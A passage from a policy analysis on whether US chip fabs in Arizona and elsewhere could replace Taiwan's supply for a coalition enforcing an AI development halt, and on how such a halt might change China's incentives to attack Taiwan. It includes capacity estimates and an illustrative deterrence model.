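These dates could easily move. TSMC delayed its first fab because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). TSMC planned to open the second fab in 2026, then postponed it to 2028. In January, Focus Taiwan reported that American customers had persuaded the company to bring it forward to 2027. Tom's Hardware expects limited volumes that year because it takes months to get the first machines working together. TrendForce's *TSMC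 Reportedly Pulls Arizona Third Fab to 2027, Ahead by One Year* (2025) also gave 2027 as the third fab's start date, which is hardly possible if its machines arrive in September. A planner should allow for an error of at least a year, and more for the plants with no date.

TSMC doesn't publish Arizona's monthly output. PolicyRisk's *TSMC Fab 21 Phase 2 (Arizona)*, a database entry based on press reports, puts the first fab at 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month and the second fab's target at 50,000. The first fab's range looks plausible when checked roughly against Apple's orders. AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) reports that the fab is making over 100 million chips for Apple this year. If they were all phone processors of about 100 square millimetres, each wafer would yield around 575 working chips and Apple would need 14,500 wafers a month. Some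 are probably smaller chips for watches, which would lower that number. Apple seems to take a large part of the fab's output.

TSMC does not yet make 2- or 3-nanometre chips in Arizona. Once TSMC has finished all the fabs it has announced, Arizona will have about 30 percent of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*, which gives no year for this. PolicyRisk expects TSMC's second Arizona fab to have about a quarter of the world's 3-nanometre capacity. That seems too high, because TSMC told investors on its October earnings call that it is adding two more 3-nanometre fabs in Taiwan and one in Japan.

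### What Arizona still needs from Taiwan

Arizona most urgently needs packaging. TSMC has no advanced packaging line in Phoenix, so an AI processor made there has to go to Taiwan to be joined to its memory. If the packaging plant takes as long to build as a new fab, two to four years, it will open between 2028 and 2030. TSMC is short of packaging capacity even in normal times. In July it told investors that competitors' packaging would help its wafer business, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

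| What Arizona gets from Taiwan | When the dependence should end |
|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | 2028 to 2030, if construction goes normally |
| New manufacturing processes | No date, though TSMC plans a research centre in Arizona |
| Experienced engineers to install and tune machines | No date, though local training has begun |
| Parts, masks and services from specialist suppliers | No date |
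| Bottom layers for the newest high-bandwidth memory | No date, but older memory does not need them |

The suppliers may be harder to move than the fabs, and nobody has published a schedule for replacing them. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) reports that Taiwan has more than 300 chip companies, covering design, masks, fabrication, packaging and testing. Nvidia's newest AI platform, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

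TSMC's first fab in Arizona could probably keep running for some time without Taiwan. It employs many of the company's more than 3,500 workers in the state, and the City of Phoenix says its yields are comparable to those in Taiwan. But if a machine broke or the fab had to make a new chip design, it might need parts, masks or engineers that nobody could send.

### Intel, Samsung and Micron

Intel makes advanced processors in Arizona and packages chips in New Mexico. In an emergency, its packaging lines might be more useful than its fabs. An Nvidia processor designed for TSMC's process can't be made with Intel's without a redesign, which would probably take more than a year. Switching to Intel's packaging also requires new engineering and testing, but the processor itself could stay much the same.

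The US government has some influence over Intel through the stake it took in the company in return for subsidies. According to the Congressional Research Service, the deal also released Intel from the construction deadlines in its original subsidy contract, so the government gave up one way to make Intel build quickly.

Samsung announced a fab in Taylor, Texas, in 2021 and planned to start production in 2024, but has since delayed the start. The fab could eventually make AI processors, though moving an Nvidia chip there would require redesigning it.

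Micron makes very little of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the United States. It expects the first wafers from its new Idaho fab in 2027. Its first New York fab has slipped from 2028 to the third quarter of 2030. CNAS notes that HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so a new fab can produce fewer gigabytes of HBM than of ordinary memory.

TSMC is also looking at a site in Texas. It is in talks about using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, but insists on running any shared plant itself. These plans are too early to count as replacement capacity.

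### The January 2026 agreement

In January 2026 Taiwanese companies committed to investing $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide them with $250 billion in credit, according to the Stimson Center. The credit funds nothing until companies borrow it, so the two sums do not amount to $500 billion in new factories. NIST says the credit is meant to bring other parts of the chip supply chain to the United States. That could reduce Arizona's dependence on Taiwanese suppliers, which another fab would not do.

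The Trump administration also has a target of 40 percent, but people use the number for different things. The Stimson Center describes it as the share of American demand for advanced chips that American factories should meet by the end of Trump's term in January 2029. In February, Taiwan's Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said that moving 40 percent of Taiwan's chip capacity to the United States was "impossible". Trump has said he expects the United States to have 50 percent of chip manufacturing by 2029. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had earlier proposed a "50-50 split" with Taiwan.

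Taipei is right about capacity. Nearly all of TSMC's existing advanced plants are in Taiwan, and the company plans to build 13 more there over the next few years and five or six abroad, so only about 30 percent of the new plants will be outside the island. *TSMC Expands Arizona Investment by $100B as Earnings Soar* (In Business Phoenix) quotes TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, as saying that it takes more than five years to develop a technology, prepare the capacity and reach high volume.

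The target of half of all chip manufacturing is even less realistic. The Congressional Research Service puts the American share of world capacity at about 10 percent in 2022, down from 37 percent in 1990. Meeting 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips is the most plausible of these targets, but it would probably require the third Arizona fab to open early.

### Taiwan's rule on its newest processes

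In April 2025 Taiwan's parliament passed a law that bars TSMC from taking its most advanced process abroad and requires government approval for its foreign projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab*. Some Taiwanese officials have since talked about keeping foreign fabs two generations behind.

TSMC began 2-nanometre production in Taiwan in late 2025 and plans to follow it with a process called A14 in 2028. If foreign fabs had to stay one generation behind, the third Arizona fab could start 2-nanometre production once A14 was running in Taiwan. A two-generation gap could delay that start until around 2030 or later.

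The rule should affect AI chips less than phone chips, because AI processors are usually made with an older process. Nvidia's 2026 processors use a 3-nanometre process, which TSMC introduced in Taiwan at the end of 2022 and plans to start in Arizona in 2027. A coalition under a halt would also need the newest process less, since it would mainly be replacing existing chips.

### How many chips could US sites finish?

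Suppose Taiwan's output stopped today, and Washington ordered TSMC to use half its Arizona wafers for AI processors. If the first fab makes 20,000 wafers a month, the middle of PolicyRisk's range, 10,000 would be available. A wafer yields about 60 H100-equivalents of Nvidia's B200 processors, as in the earlier calculation for replacement fabs, so the result would be

10,000 × 12 × 60 = 7.2 million H100-equivalents a year.

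That is more than the 6 million the coalition needs. The first fab can already make the right kind of processor, because the B200 uses a 4-nanometre process. But nearly all the processors would be unfinished, because the United States would have nowhere to package them in large numbers.

TSMC does its advanced packaging on wafers as well, and each one holds about 16 B200s, or 40 H100-equivalents. Packaging 6 million H100-equivalents would take 150,000 wafers a year, or 12,500 a month. Intel's plant in New Mexico might package some chips after months of engineering work. South Korean packaging companies could also adapt their lines, and using them would probably be the coalition's quickest way to get finished chips.

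For 2028, I assume that the second fab runs at half its target and a packaging plant handles 5,000 wafers a month. For the 2030 figures in the table, I assume that the second fab has reached its target, the third fab makes 20,000 wafers a month and packaging has grown to 15,000. TSMC has not published figures for the third fab or for packaging, so my numbers for those are guesses.

| | Today | 2028 | 2030 |
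|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's Arizona wafers a month | 20,000 | 45,000 | 90,000 |
| Processors from half of them, in H100-equivalents a year | 7.2 million | 16.2 million | 32.4 million |
| Packaging wafers a month | Almost none | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Finished chips, in H100-equivalents a year | Almost none | 2.4 million | 7.2 million |
| Share of the coalition's 6 million | Near zero | 40 percent | 120 percent |

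Packaging limits the figure in every column. If the packaging plant opened late, the 2028 figure could still be zero, however many processors the fabs made. Newer processors would raise all the figures somewhat, because each one does more work than a B200.

Memory would be the next limit. Each B200 needs eight stacks of HBM, so making 6 million H100-equivalents a year, or 2.4 million B200s, would take about 19 million stacks. South Korea could supply them if the war didn't spread there. If it did, American sites would depend on Micron, and even the 2030 figure would look too high. CNAS reports that SK Hynix's chief executive has said the current memory shortage could last until 2030.

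On these numbers, American factories look much more adequate for a halt than for a race. Even in 2030, they could supply only 12 percent of the 60 million new H100-equivalents that the racing coalition in the earlier comparison needed in a year. With the same supply, a halted coalition could replace its worn-out chips and have new ones left over. It would gain more from building packaging plants early than from adding a sixth or seventh fab.

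### Whether the factories come in time

Forecasts of when AI will be able to take over AI research from people range from 2027 to around 2040. If the earliest forecasts are right, such AI will arrive when Arizona has one fab in full production, another just starting and no advanced packaging plant. For similar reasons, the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Taiwanese investment in American factories will make much difference before the AI competition with China reaches a decisive stage.

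Most AI forecasts assume that American companies continue at full speed. If a halt stopped those companies, the relevant date would be when Chinese researchers, with fewer chips and no American models left to copy, could automate AI research themselves. That might be several years later than the forecasts predict, which would give the packaging plants time to open. But if a coalition formed in 2027 lost Taiwan, it would have almost no finished chips from American sites for at least its first year or two.

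### Security in Arizona

Taiwan is about 130 kilometres from the Chinese coast at the nearest point, while the fabs in Phoenix, Arizona, are more than 10,000 kilometres away. Of China's missiles, only the intercontinental ones could reach Phoenix, and nearly all of those carry nuclear warheads. An attack on the fabs there would also be an attack on the American mainland, so Beijing would have far more reason to hold back than in Taiwan.

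Hackers can attack a fab from any distance. In 2018 a computer virus stopped production at several TSMC fabs in Taiwan for up to three days, after staff installed a new machine without checking it for viruses. The Arizona site will be installing new machines for years. A deliberate attack could do more damage than that virus, especially if it altered settings without anyone noticing and ruined months of wafers. Inspectors' cameras and counters would need protection too, since an attacker could use them to get into the fab's network or falsify the chip count.

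Insiders are a risk in both Taiwan and Arizona. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over the theft of secrets about TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Production in Arizona gives more employees and suppliers access to such secrets, but most of TSMC's engineers remain in Taiwan, so the risk is still greater there. SMIC couldn't copy a whole 2-nanometre process without EUV machines, but it might still use stolen knowledge about materials, packaging or yield. That would help China even if every fab in Arizona kept running.

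Water is a worry in Phoenix, a desert city that relies partly on the shrinking Colorado River. TSMC plans to recycle most of the water it uses there, but the site will need more as it grows. Electricity is less of a problem than in Taiwan, because a Chinese blockade could not cut Arizona off from American gas, nuclear and solar power. A local failure could still be expensive, as Samsung found when a winter storm stopped its Texas fab for weeks. All of TSMC's Arizona plants will be on two campuses in Phoenix, so a serious regional power cut could stop them all, a risk that a site in Texas would spread.

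Factories in Arizona would still depend on many of the same imported machines and chemicals as those in Taiwan. They would also need gallium and germanium, almost all of which comes from Chinese companies. The Stimson Center reports that Chinese exports of germanium to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024, and warns that alternative suppliers could take many years to develop. A stockpile would help, because advanced processors use only small amounts of these metals. The United States produces a lot of its own helium, so the Arizona factories are less vulnerable than Taiwan's to another closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

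Chip factories in Arizona are much safer from the events that could stop Taiwan's production for years. They aren't clearly safer from cyberattack or theft, and the coalition would need to spend money defending against both.

### What American factories would add to a halt

Inspection would be legally simpler in the United States than in Taiwan. Congress could require chipmakers to report every AI processor and admit foreign inspectors, without negotiating through unofficial embassies or deciding whether Taiwan is a state. American export law also applies directly to chips exported from Arizona. Until the packaging plant opens, though, inspectors would have to follow processors made in Arizona to Taiwan and back.

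Other members of the coalition might worry that the US government could break the halt more easily if the factories were in the United States. It could expel inspectors, seize the finished chips and start a large training run. Taiwan's control of the factories makes that harder today. Members could reduce the risk by keeping some production in Japan or South Korea and by sending inspectors from several countries to Phoenix.

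A chip supply that survived a war would make a large difference after a few years. In the earlier war example, which had no replacement factories, the coalition had only 12 million H100-equivalents left in 2030 and none in 2031. If American factories finished 2.4 million in 2028, 4.8 million in 2029 and 7.2 million in each of the next two years, the coalition would have about 26 million in 2030 and 22 million in 2031. China, supplied only by its own factories at a million a year, would have about 5 million.

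If a shortage of engineers and machines delayed that output by two years, the coalition would have about 14 million in 2030 and 7 million in 2031. It would still have slightly more chips than China, but its lead would no longer make up for much better Chinese methods. If Huawei's output matched the high estimate, China would be ahead even sooner.

American factories would not reduce China's existing stock of chips or the number its own plants add each year. They also would not stop smuggling from Taiwan, where most of TSMC's advanced fabs will remain. The coalition would need inspectors in both Taiwan and the United States, and moving production could also affect Beijing's decision about when to attack.

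A halt might stop companies from building the American plants. TSMC is expanding in Arizona because customers want more chips, and CNAS reports that customers had booked all of the fourth fab's capacity before construction began. A cap of 6 million H100-equivalents a year would eliminate much of that demand. TSMC already expects its foreign fabs to reduce its gross profit margin by three to four percentage points over the next few years, and without that demand it would have little commercial reason to build spare capacity. If the coalition wants American packaging and memory plants as insurance against losing Taiwan, its governments will probably have to pay for them.

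## Judging whether a halt makes an attack on Taiwan more likely

A halt could change how likely China is to blockade or invade Taiwan. It would alter what China stands to gain and lose from an attack, and it could weaken the United States' reasons to defend the island. Analysts already disagree about how Taiwan's chips affect the chance of war during the AI race, and most of their arguments also apply to a halt.

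### The silicon shield

Taiwan hopes its chips provide a "silicon shield", a phrase the journalist Craig Addison made popular with a book in 2001. The idea is that China holds back from attacking because its factories need the chips, and that the United States would fight because its companies need them too.

The claim is hard to test, because peace in the Taiwan Strait has other possible causes. The last major fighting there was in 1958, and Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987. In the decades between, American warships and the weakness of China's navy seem to have been enough to keep the peace. In 1996, when Taiwan was already an important chip producer, China still fired missiles into the sea near the island's main ports.

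Research on trade in general gives some support to the idea that Taiwan's chip industry deters an attack. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* describes the evidence that trade promotes peace as strong. It also describes the economist Albert Hirschman's 1945 objection that when one country depends on trade much more than its partner does, the partner can use that trade to coerce it.

The shield also works only if a war would end the trade. The MIT Security Studies Program's *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce* calls this an unquestioned assumption and argues that states often keep trading while they fight. If Beijing expected foreign companies to keep doing business during a war over Taiwan, the threat of losing that business would deter it less. In RAND's unification scenario, the industry players saw little choice but to deal with the fabs' new owners, which would have confirmed that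 expectation.

### Chokepoints instead of trade

Pham and Scholten's *The Chain of Peace* (2026), the most careful recent defence of the shield, gives a different account of how it works. It summarises their journal study, which found that trade still deters war but that what countries trade matters more than how much. Their explanation starts with what a conqueror can take. Japan seized oil fields in Southeast Asia during the Second World War because whoever held the ground could pump the oil. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite its large trade with Europe, and found other buyers for its energy fairly easily.

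A chip factory would be hard to capture and keep running, because TSMC relies on foreign machines, software and chemicals that no single country controls. Pham and Scholten call this dependence a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields. They argue that if TSMC could make advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, its factories would give China a reason to invade.

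Pham and Scholten also explain how the protection could fail. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade discourages war only while leaders expect it to continue. American export controls have led Chinese leaders to expect that it won't, so China is replacing its foreign suppliers, and each replacement reduces the harm a war would do to China. New factories in the United States similarly reduce the harm to America. Pham and Scholten therefore want narrow export controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them. They admit that someone who thought the danger of war was greatest in the next few years might reasonably prefer to keep the technological edge.

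Their argument is convincing if the attacker wants to use the fabs, but much less so if it wants to destroy them to deprive the United States of chips, because such an attacker would not care whether ASML still sent spare parts to Taiwan. Foreign suppliers could punish China by cutting off its own chip factories, but a coalition's embargo would already have done that.

### The shield as a target

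Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggest in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (2025) that the chips may be becoming a reason to attack. The American lead in AI rests largely on chips made in Taiwan, which export controls increasingly keep from China. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was close to a breakthrough and that China would not catch up, they might try to slow it down, just as Washington has tried to slow China. Taking Taiwan would do this and also achieve unification. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick cite China's 2025 restrictions on rare earth exports as a sign that it is becoming more willing to escalate.

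Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who has lived in Taipei on and off for two decades, made much the same argument six months earlier in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*. In his view, China has had reason to wait because its army and manufacturing grow stronger relative to America's every year, which should make a later attack easier. But if the United States is about to develop AI that matters in war, and China can't get the chips to match it, waiting becomes dangerous and Beijing does better to attack soon.

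In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, from January 2026, Thompson adds that China would not need to invade. If the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be "taking TSMC off of the board", and missiles could do that. A coalition should worry most about this kind of attack, because China would not have to land an army or run captured fabs.

Thompson proposes making China depend on Taiwan again. Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips and Huawei could order from TSMC, while Washington would tighten the ban on chipmaking equipment so that China's own foundries fell behind. A coalition can't do this with AI chips, because its purpose is to keep them from a holdout. It could still keep China dependent on Taiwan for the ordinary chips used in phones, cars and appliances.

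### The closing window

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also think that American chip factories could lead Beijing to act sooner. An attack would badly disrupt American AI while the United States depends on Taiwan, but it would achieve much less once TSMC's Arizona plants could operate without Taiwan, which the two did not expect before 2030. China therefore has a reason to act before then if it is going to act at all.

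Several political dates fall in the same period. Xi Jinping has ordered the Chinese military to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027, though this is a deadline for readiness, not a date for war. The Communist Party holds its next congress in late 2027, perhaps Xi's last as leader. Taiwan and the United States both elect presidents in 2028.

A halt would make this window close sooner, because a halted coalition needs far fewer chips from American plants than a racing one. For the same reason, an attack before the window closed would do the coalition less damage, so Beijing would have less reason to attack as well as less time.

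Other trends give China a reason to wait. Huawei's output is growing, and China may have its own EUV machines around 2030. A Chinese leader who expected to overcome the chip shortage in five years would have little reason to fight over it now.

### Reasons to doubt that AI would start the war

Sherry Hsiao of the Council on Foreign Relations replies that the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance much more for Washington than for Beijing. China's leaders wanted the island long before large language models existed, and Xi has tied his legacy to getting it. He told Trump when they met in May 2026 that Taiwan was the most important issue between China and the United States. Hsiao also argues that if Beijing wanted Taiwan for its chips, it would not be considering a ban on its own companies' use of TSMC.

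Hsiao is probably right that the main motive is political, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say so too. But the point about TSMC is evidence only against the idea that China wants to capture the fabs. A government that meant to destroy them, or thought it might have to, would also want its own companies to stop relying on them first. Chinese efforts to do without Taiwan fit both explanations, so we can learn little from them about which is true.

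Research on preventive war, a war that a country starts because it expects to be weaker later, gives more reasons for doubt. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most tasks, might lead to such a war. They judged the probability low in absolute terms. They also thought a country with a monopoly on AGI was more likely to start a war to keep it than its rivals were to start one to prevent it.

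In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect many politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. They claim, more modestly, that an AI race makes a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

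Some of these doubts apply less to Taiwan than to other targets. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. That is a good objection to threats against data centres, but TSMC's main fabs are in a few places close to the Chinese coast, on land that Beijing considers its own. China could stop most of America's chip supply without striking the United States.

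The essay's other objection also applies to Taiwan. Intelligence about a rival's AI is unlikely to be good enough to warrant a war, and no particular level of progress clearly justifies an attack. Chinese leaders would have to decide whether to attack based on rumours, published models and American speeches.

This evidence suggests that AI alone probably wouldn't lead China to attack. But it could turn a crisis that began for political reasons into an attack, or cause a leader who already meant to attack to do it earlier. Even these limited effects matter, because a war over Taiwan would be so destructive.

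### What a halt would change for Beijing

If American companies really stop, China no longer has to fear an American lead that it can't overcome. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, describes the AI race as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather that nobody raced but will race if it thinks the other is. On this view, a halt that Beijing could verify would remove the fear that makes the chips worth attacking, even if China did not join.

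The coalition's embargo would weaken one deterrent to an attack, because China would have fewer AI chips from Taiwan to lose, and none if the embargo also stopped the smuggling. How much this mattered would depend on ordinary chips. China would lose all the ordinary chips it buys from Taiwan if it attacked, which gives the coalition another reason to leave that trade alone.

A halt also gives Beijing a new reason to destroy the fabs. The coalition would count its new chips at the fabs and get replacement chips from them, so an attack could weaken the halt even if China gained no chips from it.

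### Whether Beijing would believe it

All of this depends on whether Chinese leaders think the halt is real. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study the similar problem of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They expect two main difficulties.

The power shift problem is that a promise a country keeps while it is constrained may mean little once it has overwhelming power, because it would then gain so much by breaking it. An aggressive government could behave well for years until it had that power. The type shift problem is that governments change. Even if Beijing trusted the current president, it could not know who would win the next election or how that person would behave.

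A halt should be easier to believe than the promise that Patell and Guest discuss, since the United States would not have the dangerous AI. But both difficulties remain in a different form, because the coalition would keep its existing chips. Chinese planners would know that an American president who abandoned the halt could use a tenth of those chips to finish a very large training run within days.

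The coalition could make its halt much more believable by dismantling its largest clusters, since they would take months to rebuild. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes the feared action difficult or impossible. Dismantling the clusters would also slow the coalition's response to a Chinese project. The best compromise might be a partial dismantling that spreads the chips over many monitored buildings and stores their fast network equipment elsewhere.

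Beijing might suspect the companies as well as the government. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. The analysts treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. If they still think that way, an official announcement that government projects had stopped would not reassure them much.

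A holdout also has trouble checking whether the coalition is complying, because it has no inspectors of its own inside the halt. The coalition could invite Chinese observers to American data centres, or publish chip counts certified by inspectors from countries that Beijing trusts. This would be worth doing even for a country that had rejected the halt, because the coalition has a strong interest in Beijing knowing the truth.

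Reassurance may work without complete trust. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may already doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use it against them. If so, a modest increase in trust could be enough to keep a government from going to war. The reassurance also has to last only until the balance of power changes in some other way.

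### American and Taiwanese reasons

Taiwan's government has tied its case for American protection closely to the AI race. In November 2026 its foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States was competing with China for dominance in superintelligence and could not win without Taiwan, according to Voice of America's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). The State Department replied warmly but in more general terms, praising Taiwan's trade, manufacturing, public health and democracy, and welcoming TSMC's investment in Arizona. AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026) reports that Taiwan had presented itself as a reliable supplier for the AI revolution at a trade show two months before Lin's article.

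A halt would undercut Lin's argument, because the United States would no longer be trying to win that race. Some Americans already reject the argument. Goldstein (2026), in *Don’t let Taiwan’s silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, argues that protecting TSMC's factories can't justify fighting a nuclear power close to its coast. Goldstein also suggests that TSMC's spending in the United States may come to look like a large bribe for American protection. Hsiao wants Washington to use its dependence on Taiwan to persuade Americans and Beijing that peace there matters, and a halt would make that harder too.

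A halt would not remove most of the reasons to defend Taiwan. American companies would still need Taiwan's phone and car chips, and a war would still cost the world economy trillions of dollars. If Taiwan fell, Japan would still have a hostile navy near its southern islands, and other allies would question whether they could rely on American promises. The coalition would also have a new reason to defend Taiwan, because it would count chips at the fabs there.

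That new reason could weaken within a few years. Once American plants could replace the coalition's worn-out chips, a president might decide that the halt could survive without Taiwan. Pham and Scholten make this point about American factories in general, and it applies more strongly to a coalition that needs so few chips. Losing Taiwan's fabs would slow AI in most of the world, but the main AI chip factories left running at full speed would be in China, so supporters of a halt who might welcome the loss would be mistaken.

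Taiwan's government can see these incentives too, and it may conclude that it is safer if the race continues. In return for a halt, it would want a firmer American commitment that did not depend on AI, so it might ask for a treaty or a larger American force nearby. It would also need to do more to defend itself. David Feith, a former White House official, thinks nobody can replace Taiwan's role in AI for the foreseeable future, but would be concerned if the island spent too little on asymmetric defence, the cheap missiles, mines and drones that a small country can use against a large one (Fan 2026, *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). With less income from AI chips, Taiwan would find this spending harder to afford.

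### An illustrative comparison

A simple calculation can show how these effects combine. Suppose that Beijing attacks if

B + R > C,

where B is the value it places on unification, R is the advantage in AI that it expects to gain from an attack, and C is what it expects the attack to cost. C includes military and economic losses and the risk that the United States joins in. The units are invented, so only the comparisons between cases mean anything.

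| Case | B | R | C | Margin: C − (B + R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The race continues | 40 | 20 | 90 | 30 |
| A halt that Beijing trusts, with chips denied | 40 | 5 | 80 | 35 |
| A halt that Beijing distrusts, with chips denied | 40 | 30 | 80 | 10 |

The margin is how far an attack falls short of being worthwhile. B stays at 40 throughout because, as Hsiao argues, Beijing wants Taiwan for reasons that have little to do with AI.

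R is 20 in the race because an attack would deprive American companies of new chips and slow them down. A trusted halt reduces it to 5, since American companies have already stopped. The remaining 5 is the value of destroying the coalition's control point and its supply of replacements.

In a distrusted halt, R rises to 30, higher than in the race. During a race, Beijing can follow American progress through the models that companies release. If releases stop and Beijing suspects a secret project, it has to guess how advanced that project is, and may overestimate it. It would also see the embargo as preparation for American dominance and the halt as a cover for it.

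C falls from 90 to 80 in both halts. Five units of the drop stand for the Taiwanese AI chips that China no longer receives and so can't lose, and the other five stand for Washington's weaker reasons to fight.

On these numbers, a trusted halt makes an attack slightly less attractive than the race does, and a distrusted halt makes it much more attractive. The trusted halt reduces the attraction only because R falls by 15 while C falls by 10. If C fell by more than 15, even a halt that Beijing trusted completely would make an attack more attractive than the race does.

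### Different numbers

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the new margins. A negative margin means that Beijing attacks.

| Assumption | Race | Trusted halt | Distrusted halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 30 | 35 | 10 |
| Beijing doubts that AI will be decisive: R is 5 in every case | 45 | 35 | 35 |
| The United States seems close to a breakthrough: R is 45 in the race and 55 in a distrusted halt | 5 | 35 | −15 |
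| A halt badly weakens American support: C is 70 in both halts | 30 | 25 | 0 |
| Ordinary chips still flow and American support grows firmer: C is 90 in both halts | 30 | 45 | 20 |
| Taiwan moves towards formal independence: B is 60 in every case | 10 | 15 | −10 |

The second row is a problem for supporters of a halt. If Chinese leaders think the talk of superintelligence is hype, which Powers-Riggs and Bresnick consider possible, a halt can't reassure them and only reduces what China would lose by attacking. The third row shows the opposite case, where the closer the United States seems to superintelligence, the more a halt helps keep peace in the Taiwan Strait if China trusts it, and the more dangerous the halt becomes if China doesn't.

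Beijing is unlikely to trust a halt completely or not at all. Let p be its confidence that the halt is real, from 0 to 1. If it weighs the two possibilities by their probability, then

R = 5p + 30(1 − p) = 30 − 25p,

and with B at 40 and C at 80 the margin is 10 + 25p. This equals the race's margin of 30 when p is 0.8. So Beijing would have to be at least 80 percent confident in the halt before an attack became less attractive than it is in the race.

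A higher C lowers the confidence required. If firmer American commitments restored five of the lost units, the margin would be 15 + 25p and the required confidence would be 60 percent. If C returned to 90, it would be 40 percent. The coalition can therefore make up for limited trust by defending Taiwan better, which may be easier than convincing Beijing that no secret project exists.

### What the comparison leaves out

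Beijing has several ways to attack, each with its own gains and losses, but the comparison treats them as a single choice. Suppose that in a distrusted halt a quarantine would bring Beijing 10 units of political value and 12 of AI advantage, against losses of 20. Beijing would gain 2 units on balance, even if an invasion would leave it 10 worse off. Forms of pressure with smaller losses could therefore become attractive before an invasion does, and a coalition that watched only for an invasion fleet would miss them.

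It also leaves out the chance of failure. China gets unification only if an invasion succeeds, but its missiles could destroy the fabs even if its landing failed. Mines and coastal missiles therefore reduce the expected value of B more than that of R. To protect against Thompson's missile strike, the coalition would need air defences around the fabs and a supply of chips from elsewhere so that destroying the fabs would achieve less.

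The calculation also leaves out time, so it does not show the closing window. With the original numbers, the window would make no difference, because an attack isn't worthwhile now and would be even less so once American plants opened. The window would matter if the race became much more frightening. With R at 55, an attack during the race would bring a net gain of 5 units. If new American plants then cut R to 25, an attack would bring a net loss of 25. A Chinese leader who foresaw this would have a reason to attack before the plants opened.

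The three terms are also less independent than they look in the equation. A leader who already wants to take Taiwan may exaggerate the threat from American AI as a justification. The coalition's actions can change C, and enforcing the halt could provoke China for reasons unrelated to the value of chips.

Finally, whether a government goes to war depends on more than whether it expects to gain. Ships can collide during a quarantine, or a commander can misread an exercise, and Rendall and colleagues think AI would make such crises harder to control. A larger margin between expected losses and gains leaves more room for mistakes, but it can't be converted into a probability of war.

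### Signs to watch

Nobody can measure B, R or C directly. Outsiders can look for signs that one of them has moved.

| Term | Signs that an attack is becoming more likely | Signs that it is becoming less likely |
|---|---|---|
| B, the value of unification | Beijing sets a deadline, or Taiwan changes its constitution or official name | Official talks between Beijing and Taipei resume |
| R, the AI advantage | Chinese leaders call American AI a threat to the country's survival or accuse the coalition of a secret project | Chinese observers accept invitations to visit data centres, or American packaging plants open |
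| C, the cost of attacking | China stockpiles oil and food unusually fast, gets its own EUV machines working, or sees American arms deliveries slip | Taiwan buys more mines, missiles and drones, or Japan agrees in advance to let American forces use its bases |

Some of these signs are ambiguous. China might stockpile oil because of trouble in the Persian Gulf, and it would want its own EUV machines whatever it planned for Taiwan. New packaging plants in Arizona reduce R once they are running, but during construction Beijing may conclude that it has little time left to act. The plants could also lower C later if they made Washington less willing to fight.

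Changes in what Chinese leaders believe about AI may be the most useful sign and the hardest to read. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick conclude that top leaders' perceptions matter most, yet outsiders can barely tell whether Xi thinks AGI is near. Spending offers some evidence. In 2025 Chinese policy seemed to favour putting AI into robots and factories over racing to AGI, which suggests a low R. If Beijing moved scarce chips from those uses into one large national project, R would probably be rising, and the coalition would have a reason to strengthen Taiwan's defences before tightening the embargo further.

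## Enforcing the halt against Beijing, and bargaining with it, while Taiwan is exposed

A chip embargo would slow a Chinese superintelligence project but might not stop it. The coalition therefore has to decide in advance what it would do if a project came close to success. It can threaten to disrupt the project or offer Beijing enough to abandon it. Taiwan complicates both options, because it is the easiest place for China to retaliate and because concessions on Taiwan are what Beijing most wants from Washington.

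### The draft's escalating responses

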